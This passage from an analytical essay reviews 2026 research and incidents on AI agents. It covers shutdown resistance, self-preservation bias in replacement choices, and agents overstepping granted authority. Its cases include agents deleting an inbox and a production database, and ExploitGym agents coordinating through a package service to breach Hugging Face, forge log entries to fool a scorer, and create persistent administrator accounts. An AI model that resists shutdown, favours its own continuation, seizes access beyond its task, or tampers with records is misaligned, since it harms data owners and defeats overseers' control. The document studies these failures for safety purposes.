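By this test, most of Qwen's failures seem to come from doubt about the request. On Terminal-Bench, it failed to comply in 1.8% of tests after a successful check and in 28.7% of the others. According to an AI classifier, 39% of all non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench gave suspicion of the request as a reason, and most of these came from Qwen. But the models chose whether to check, and a model that is inclined to obey may also be more inclined to check, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

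Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain all the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some of these replies showed confusion rather than resistance. In nearly a fifth of the classified SWE-chat cases, the model accepted the order but used the command for postponing it. Others look more like resistance. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

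On Terminal-Bench, AI systems put the task ahead of the order in 22% of non-compliant replies and argued that the work was nearly finished in another 5%. Together, these replies make up about 1% of all tests. The true share could be higher, because 24% of non-compliant replies gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

The trade-off is also weaker than the table suggests. All the planted requests used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt. When the same words arrived as an ordinary unsigned message, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 50 times, and Fable 5 obeyed 48 times. These three models mostly distinguished an unsigned message addressed to them from a line in a file. A single rate for "shutdown resistance" would also average over large differences between benchmarks. About half of Fable 5's failures came from the token-budget warning, which it failed to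 obey in 35 of 50 tests on Terminal-Bench but only 1 of 50 on SWE-bench.

### Comparing models from the same developer

Qwen and Fable 5 differ in capability, but their developers also train models differently. Comparing smaller or older models with larger or newer ones from the same developer reduces this difference in training. Biyani and colleagues gave their plainest request, unsigned, to 19 models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, which allows some comparisons of this kind.

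Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how models reason about being replaced. They showed 23 models the test scores of a deployed AI system and a slightly better candidate, and asked which one to use. Each of 1,000 scenarios came up twice, once with the model cast as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured whichever system it was playing, although the scores hadn't changed.

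| Smaller or older model | Rate | Larger or newer model | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 78% | Qwen 3.8 27B | 6% | failing to stop |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | failing to stop |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% | Kimi K3 | 4% | failing to stop |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | failing to stop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | favouring itself |
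| gpt-oss-20b | 55% | gpt-oss-120b | 52% | favouring itself |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | favouring itself |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | favouring itself |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29% | GPT-5-Mini | 46% | favouring itself |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20% | GPT-5.2-Chat | 61% | favouring itself |

Most of these pairs go against the premise, but several of the gaps are within the noise. In the run with all six requests, the same plain request on the same number of SWE-bench tasks produced different rates: 12% instead of 6% for Qwen 3.8 27B, 18% instead of 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 10% instead of 4% for Kimi K3. Qwen's fall from 78% is much too large to be noise, but the other gaps may be. Sonnet 5 is an exception among Anthropic's models. It failed to stop in 44% of its tests, while the older Opus 4.5 failed in 8%, and Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 never failed.

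Migliarini and colleagues also give each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of general ability, as a measure of capability. Across all 23 models, the correlation between that score and the self-preservation rate is about −0.2. This is weak, and slightly in the opposite direction from what we would expect if more capable models resisted being stopped more often.

Training made a larger difference than most of the changes in size. Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, but one was further trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version favoured itself in 33% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the other, although their GPQA scores were only five points apart. The amount of reasoning also mattered, even with no change in training. gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 70% of scenarios when set to reason briefly and 38% when set to reason at length.

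More reasoning may also help a model recognise that it is being tested. Adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" lowered the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33% to 20%, but made almost no difference for the non-reasoning version. If capable models are better at spotting tests, they could score well without being any more obedient in ordinary use. *ShutdownMod* reduces this problem by using real developers' sessions. Two AI judges rated how likely its transcripts were to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, compared with 0.95 or more for the two benchmarks and 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. However, these ratings don't show whether the tested models noticed they were being tested.

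A low self-preservation rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. All of these figures concern advice about a replacement, which is quite different from obeying an order to stop.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models computer tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In two of the seven tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with controls that would shut down the agent's machine or a training run. The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. No other model exceeded 6.5%. The rate therefore varied more by developer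 than by a model's place in its developer's range.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most obedient models in *ShutdownMod* and among the least obedient here. The two scores measure different things, because the shortcuts here included actions unrelated to shutdown, such as moving another team's money. Still, they suggest that obeying a message to stop is weak evidence that a model will respect other limits that get in the way of its task.

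A broader set of tests shows no clear trend with model size. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) gave 24 models scores out of 5 based on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, acceptance of human control and other behaviour. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter one (3.77 against 3.31), but Mistral Large 3 scored lower than Mistral Small 3.2 (2.92 against 3.05). These are overall scores, so they are only indirect evidence about shutdown.

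### How often resistance happens and how well it works

The premise is that more capable systems are both more likely to resist being stopped and more effective when they do. The maths test gave some support to the claim about likelihood, but the larger and later experiments are, on balance, evidence against it. Today's stronger models mostly stop when someone clearly tells them to, and training seems to account for more of the variation in resistance than capability does.

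The experiments provide much less evidence about how effective resistance would be. In *ShutdownMod*, software blocked every task command that a model proposed after being asked to stop, so what the model would have achieved is unknown. A model that merely went on typing counted the same as one that would have gone on to disable its off-switch. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would have scored as fully compliant.

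Suppose one model resists 10% of orders to stop, and 1% of its attempts succeed. A more capable model resists only 1% of orders, but half of its attempts succeed. The first model would score ten times worse on a test that counts attempts, but its operator would fail to stop it only once in 1,000 orders, compared with once in 200 for the more capable model.

To separate the effects of capability and training, a developer could train models of four sizes on the same data and make two versions of each, identical except that one was also trained to obey orders to stop. Comparing sizes within a version would show the effect of capability, and comparing versions of the same size would show the effect of training. The orders should be signed, so that refusals caused by doubt about the sender aren't counted as resistance, and even the smallest model should be able to handle the task and the reply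 format.

The agent would also need to be able to tamper with the off-switch, as Biyani and colleagues suggest for future work, inside a sealed environment. Researchers could then record attempts and successes separately. In separate runs, they would tell every model to evade the shutdown, because a model that never tries provides no evidence of how well it could. Varying how much work remained when the shutdown order arrived would test the part of the premise about foresight. If larger models tried less often but succeeded more often when told to try, the premise would be wrong about how often they resist but right about how effectively. Operators would then depend more on the training that discourages resistance as models grew larger.

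## What limits the harm from a reckless agent that does not seek power?

A reckless agent that does not seek power has no stake in its own survival or in lasting control, so people can stop it by switching it off, as they would a heater. But unlike a heater, it searches for ways to finish its task, and that search can lead it to use access that nobody meant it to have. Even an agent that obeys every order to stop can do serious damage before anyone thinks of giving one.

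### Three limits

Let $A$ be the system's granted authority and $A^*$ its reachable authority. An agent finds only some part $F$ of $A^*$ and judges only some part $T$ useful for its task.

- A fixed loop can use only $A$.
- A reckless agent can use $A$ and whatever it both finds and thinks useful, or $A \cup (F \cap T)$.
- A power-seeker can use any part of $A^*$ that it has accumulated and can defend, and this part can grow for as long as it runs.

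As before, the limit on harm is the worst state that these actions can bring about.

A reckless agent stops looking for access when its task ends, and it does not resist when an administrator takes its access away. The limit on harm from a power-seeking agent also depends on how much time it has and how well people can oppose it.

A more capable agent finds more, so $F$ grows with capability. $T$ can change either way, because a better agent sees more uses for a key but may also find a repair that doesn't need one. $T$ only determines which keys the agent uses. A mistake made with an administrator's key can damage anything that key controls, even things irrelevant to the task.

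### A test server and a forgotten key

Suppose a company's test server has stopped working because the disk it shares with the backup system is full. The company gives an agent a narrow login that can read the server's logs and restart its software. The login can also read an old configuration file in which an engineer left an administrator key. The key opens the backup system, which holds copies of the customer database.

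A fixed script that restarts the software once a minute would do so 1,440 times a day without fixing anything. It could run for a year with the key available and never touch a backup.

A weak agent might read the logs, misunderstand the error and try a few pointless restarts before giving up. Even if it opened the configuration file, it might not recognise the key.

A capable agent could trace the fault to the full disk, look for something to delete, find the key and work out what it opens. It could then delete the oldest backups, restart the server and report success. It has no interest in the key or the backups, but the company may have lost its only copies of some customer records.

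A still better agent might notice what the backups contain, or clear out the test server's own temporary files instead. The chance of harm is the product of the chances that the agent finds the key, uses it, and then deletes something irreplaceable. Some invented numbers show how this product can rise and then fall:

| System | Finds the key | Uses it if found | Irreplaceable loss if used | Overall chance |
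|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Weak agent | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Able, reckless agent | 80% | 30% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Able, careful agent | 95% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

For all three agents, the worst outcome is the loss of every backup the key can delete. Capability and care change only how likely that is. If the company cancels the key, the worst outcome becomes less severe for all of them, unless they can reach the backups another way.

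*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents work through access controls that organisations built for people and services. In its example, a user signs in with a common type of access token for code repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but the user's next task may need wider access, so people hand out the broad one.

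### Choosing the more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents use more access than a task needs. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The researchers made the low-privilege tools sometimes fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. They counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all the low-privilege ones.

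Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failure made it more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Tasks involving computer infrastructure, like the server repair, had some of the highest rates. *FORTIS* (2026), a similar benchmark, describes another way this happens, in which a model treats the lack of an optional feature as authorization to use a more powerful tool that has it.

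The small models used excess privileges most often. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. But every agent received a list of the powerful tools, so none had to find them. The experiment therefore measures something like the table's second column, where a weak agent may well do worse, and leaves out the first column, where an agent's weakness protects the company. For that reason, it doesn't show that capable agents are safer around forgotten keys.

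The software around a model can matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder in which one old file was the only copy of the company's production passwords. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. Despite the extra caution, the OpenHands agents finished slightly more of their tasks.

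Instructions also helped, though less reliably. On 76 selected scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it covered, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. On the broader set of scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

### When does taking a key become power-seeking?

An agent that takes the administrator key for one repair oversteps, but it isn't seeking power, because it wants the control only for that repair. A power-seeker would also treat the key as a means to an end, but it would still want the key if the repair didn't need it.

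Keeping the key is harder to classify. An agent that leaves it in the configuration file and logs out has kept nothing. One that copies it into its notes because it might be useful later is keeping control for ends it doesn't yet have, which is power-seeking on a very small scale. But an agent might also copy the key because it copies everything it reads, and an administrator who found the notes couldn't tell which reason applied. It would be clearer evidence of power-seeking if the agent hid the copy, or made itself a second login after someone cancelled the key.

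Existing benchmarks record when agents take access they shouldn't, but provide little evidence of why. Qu and colleagues count reading a sensitive location without permission as overstepping, even if the agent never uses what it reads, and one of their categories is credential hoarding. Yang and colleagues test five risks, including "temporal persistence", which concerns how long a tool's access lasts. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both took this risk more often than any of the other four, in 16.5% and 6.6% of the relevant scenarios respectively. The models were choosing a tool for an immediate task, so this is weak evidence that they were seeking lasting access, but their choices would still have given it to them.

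Access can accumulate without any agent seeking it. If each repair has a 10% chance of leaving a copied key in notes that later agents can read, 50 repairs will leave about five keys. The next agent can therefore use more authority than the first could. Over many tasks, a series of reckless agents could gain almost as much access as a power-seeking agent, but they would not defend it, and an administrator could cancel all five keys in an afternoon.

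### Overstepping in one run out of five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AuthorizationBench, a test of whether agents stay within what a user has allowed. They started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what counted as finishing it, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. The software does not block unauthorized actions, but every task can be finished without them.

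The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the software that runs a model and connects it to tools). That made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning could help an agent notice a limit or find a reason to cross it, and we can't separate these effects using this study.

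Overstepping was also unrelated to success, occurring in 19.1% of the runs in which agents finished the task and 19.7% of those in which they didn't. This is a poor test of whether capability matters, because three of the four models barely differed, each finishing about 95% of the tasks. The fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, finished 83% and overstepped about as often as the average. In one run it had to find a sales target in its workspace. It listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps without finishing. Its search kept widening because it was failing, so skill isn't the only thing that can lead an agent to overstep.

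The stakes made little difference either. Zhang and colleagues wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that could be chance. On this evidence, an operator can't rely on agents to be much more careful when more is at risk.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked something, it first asked after it had already taken a forbidden action, too late to prevent it.

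The simulated user in these tests had instructions to refuse every forbidden proposal, but real users are more likely to approve one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent for a day's worth of actions. Some first wrote their own rules for what the agent could do, mostly choosing "ask me". In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them.

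AuthorizationBench can't show how overstepping develops over a long task, because each run lasted at most about five minutes and 35 turns. It counts only the forbidden actions that the researchers had listed in advance, so the true rate may be higher. It also uses mock services and doesn't measure the size of the harm, so an unwanted reaction on a coding website counts the same as an unauthorized payment. The researchers made sure that the forbidden route was open and usable, so the results are little evidence of how well agents discover access that is hard to find, the ability that made the able agent dangerous in the server example.

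### Do agents fail the same way each time?

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has a *bias*. One that gives a different reading every time has *variance*. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They divide a model's error into two parts and define its *incoherence* as the share that comes from variance:

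$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

A scale with a bias of 3 kg and a variance of 1 kg² has an error of 10 and an incoherence of 0.1, so nearly all of its error is systematic.

The researchers usually asked a model the same question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repair tasks, and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

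The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

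Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions but less so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and today's agents are far more capable than the models tested. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models, but several people have criticized the paper. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that most of the results on model size show no change or greater consistency in larger models. He also objects that variance's share of error doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with very little variance and even less bias would score as highly incoherent while almost never failing. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors,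 answered that this would still be "a much better position to be in". Another reply on the authors' behalf conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer reasoning goes with more inconsistency. Long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than short ones, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the term "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. The link between length and inconsistency is still the best-supported result, but it applies to tasks with a known right answer, so it doesn't show that an agent's aims become less stable.

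AuthorizationBench offers a rough check on newer models. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, 47% of these sets of three runs would contain at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. Unless these 30 tasks had an unusually low rate, an agent that oversteps once on a task will usually do it again on the same task. That looks more like bias than variance, at least on short tasks, so testing can catch much of the overstepping beforehand.

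### Erratic agents and single acts

Inconsistency makes it harder for an agent to resist its operators over a long period. Suppose the agent's plan takes 50 steps, and it carries out each one correctly 95% of the time. If a single slip ruins the plan, it succeeds in only about 8% of attempts ($0.95^{50}$). An agent that notices and corrects its slips would do much better, so this protection weakens as agents get better at correcting themselves.

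Deleting the backups takes one step. An erratic agent that deletes them in one repair out of a hundred destroys as much in that repair as an agent that deletes them every time. Over 500 repairs, the chance that it deletes them at least once is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance, but they note that this is often impractical for actions, because many can't be undone. Testing is also less likely to catch rare, erratic failures than consistent ones. A company that tested this agent on ten practice repairs before giving it access to the real server would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

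## What happened when AI agents overstepped in 2026?

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted email from its owner's inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. In April another agent deleted a company's database and its backups. In July several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These cases can be compared by what authority people had granted, what the agents reached, why they acted, what ended the incident, and what harm it did.

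### What collections of reports can tell us

Two research groups have collected large numbers of reports of agent failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases of AI incidents as they stood on 17 June 2026. They kept 695 cases in which a deployed system failed someone who was using or encountering it. They define "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots and voice assistants.

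In 261 of the 695 cases, the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. The share was 38% both where the user took part in every step (170 of 453) and where the system worked alone between check-ins (91 of 242). These figures can't show whether autonomy makes overstepping more common, because the databases hold only failures that became public. The kind of overstepping did differ between the two groups. In the first, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin. In the second, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31.

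The search also missed cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the databases held roughly 230 more.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It found 4,367 posts in which users described an agent mishandling a task, with 6,623 separate failures among them. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of these failures, consequential steps taken without asking 4.2%, and getting round a security control 1.3%. The most common failure, at 15.4%, was continuing to run without making progress. One user described an agent that failed to stop even though it was not resisting, as it apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

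People post about whatever annoys or alarms them, so these percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 of them assessing each of 23 types of failure. How often people posted about a type of failure had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it. For example, five of 17 had seen an agent get round a security control, although such cases were rare on Reddit. Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so both collections may be missing some of the worst cases.

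Neither group has a category for seeking lasting control. The closest is Wang and colleagues' type in which permission given for one purpose gradually spreads to others.

### The inbox

OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model act through a person's own apps and accounts. In February, an OpenClaw agent belonging to the AI researcher Summer Yue began deleting mail in bulk from her Gmail inbox. Wang and colleagues report that it continued despite repeated commands to stop. The agent needed only the mailbox access it had already been granted.

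One suggested explanation is that Yue's instruction was no longer in the agent's working memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the surrounding software usually cuts or summarises the older text, which can remove an instruction given at the start. The agent then continues with what remains, such as a request to tidy the inbox without the condition that came with it.

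If that is what happened, the deletions were close to mechanical persistence. A language model isn't a fixed rule like the one in MCAS, but an agent that has lost an instruction can't be treating it as an obstacle. This explains why the deletions started better than why they continued, because shortening a session usually removes the oldest text, and Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were the newest. Those messages might have waited in a queue while the agent finished deletions it had already begun, or the agent might have read them and continued. This could be resistance only if the agent read them, and even then it might have misunderstood them.

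The agent's log could settle the question by showing whether the stop messages were in the model's context when it chose its next deletion, and what it wrote about them. Without that evidence, mechanical persistence is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for the incident without assuming that the agent wanted to continue.

The remedy is similar in every case. An off-switch for an email agent should work like the cutout switches on the 737 MAX and cut the agent's connection to the mailbox, without relying on the model to comply with a message.

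### The database

In April an agent working in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the live production database of the software company PocketOS, along with its backups. The deletion took roughly nine seconds, about as long as one full activation of MCAS. A pilot could trim the aircraft back after an activation, but a company can restore a deleted database only if a copy survives elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues class this as a failure that leaves no useful chance to intervene. The agent acts too fast for anyone to order it to stop in time, so it does the same damage whether or not it would obey. The many experiments on whether models comply with shutdown requests therefore don't help predict this kind of harm.

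Press accounts differ on whether the company gave the agent the key that allowed the deletion or the agent found it. If the company gave it the key, the whole loss lay within the agent's granted authority, and someone could have predicted the worst case by listing what the key could do, however skilled the agent was. If the agent found the key, as in the test server example, a list of what the company had granted would not have included the danger, and a less capable agent might have done no harm.

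The dispute therefore affects whether the case is evidence that capability extends an agent's reach. It matters less for the worst case, because in either version of events a single agent could delete both the database and the backups. Backups that the same key can delete protect a company against a failed disk, but not against anyone who holds that key. A copy that no agent could reach would have limited the loss in either version.

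Other cases in the same collection show that access can go wrong in either way. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a company founder's database during a freeze on all changes. The freeze limited what the agent was permitted to do, but evidently no software enforced it. Google's Antigravity deleted an entire section of a disk while clearing temporary files for one project, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

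The PocketOS case shows little sign of power-seeking, whichever account is right. An agent that wanted control of the company's data would have had a reason to keep it, but this one deleted it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July incident is the best documented of the three and by far the largest. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the agents in closed software environments without direct internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

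OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the study with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

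Each agent had authority to use its own workspace, the program it was supposed to attack, and an internal service for installing software packages. Its permission was narrower, because the instructions ruled out any method except exploiting the specified flaw.

All the agents shared the package service, and discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also used the service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Starting with those credentials, they broke into Hugging Face's own systems, with about 700 agents taking part.

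According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several parts of Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours.

Nobody could have predicted this from the access OpenAI had granted, because the agents' reach depended on finding several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about. Unlike the Slammer worm, which could use only one flaw, the agents could discover new ones, so an estimate of their reach would have had to include how good they were at finding flaws. Greater capability would extend the reach of the able agent in the server example in the same way.

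### Why the agents attacked

The trouble started with tasks that had no honest solution. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

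Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them if they had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. METR concludes that the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

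The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a false belief, much as the MCAS crashes did from a false sensor reading. But MCAS responded to its error by repeating the same movement, while the agents responded with days of inventive work.

METR's analysis covers the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
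|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the agents' search for answers to copy. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better, since agents that could already calculate the flags had little need to steal them.

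These counts are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and didn't check the classification of motives in detail. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

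The agents generally understood that they were overstepping. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

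Training had encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as the run went on, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. The instructions and software around the model also made a large difference, as Qu and colleagues found with coding agents. In early experiments after the incident, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the set-up from its products.

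### Did the agents seek power?

Some of the evidence suggests power-seeking. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote about building general capabilities for the "collective". Gathering control that would be useful on any task fits the definition of power-seeking. In an earlier test, on 26 June, an agent used administrator access to create a lasting account for itself on the package service. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

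The agents also tampered with records, finding ways to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. They tried this on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board, partly because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw.

Other evidence counts against it. The tampering was almost always meant to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. It also found hardly any agents that thought of alerting a person, and none that did. Agents often put their own runs at risk for experiments that might help others, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", which an agent that wanted to keep itself going would be unlikely to do. The agent that organised much of the work on the message board apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when the agents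 it sent to look found no link to the programs they were supposed to exploit. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' self-sacrifice is weaker evidence against power-seeking than it seems, because the volunteers were adding to what the group could do. Still, the new abilities were mainly a means of passing a test. Recklessness explains most of what the agents did, along with some small-scale power-seeking for a short-lived purpose. METR did not investigate whether the same agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

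On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to become administrators again. The earlier agents had not planned to pass on this access, which shows that motive may matter little to how access builds up.

### What ended the intrusion

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every important coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and the reactions METR gives as examples were mild. One agent decided to wait for the service to recover, another considered creating a new credential but waited, and a third posted on the message board that it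 had lost access.

OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended, so it had no chance to order them to stop. The incident therefore does not show whether these agents would have resisted a shutdown.

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to prevent the breach. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down.

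OpenAI then took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and switched to a fresh copy. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another flaw and set up a new message board. Revoking credentials works if agents only use those that people leave behind, but the fix doesn't last if later agents can find new ways to gain access themselves.

The attackers took private code, production credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. They also changed code in one private repository, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected, though it had to rebuild a group of its own servers that agents had taken over. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.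 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

### The three incidents compared

| | OpenClaw, February | PocketOS, April | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
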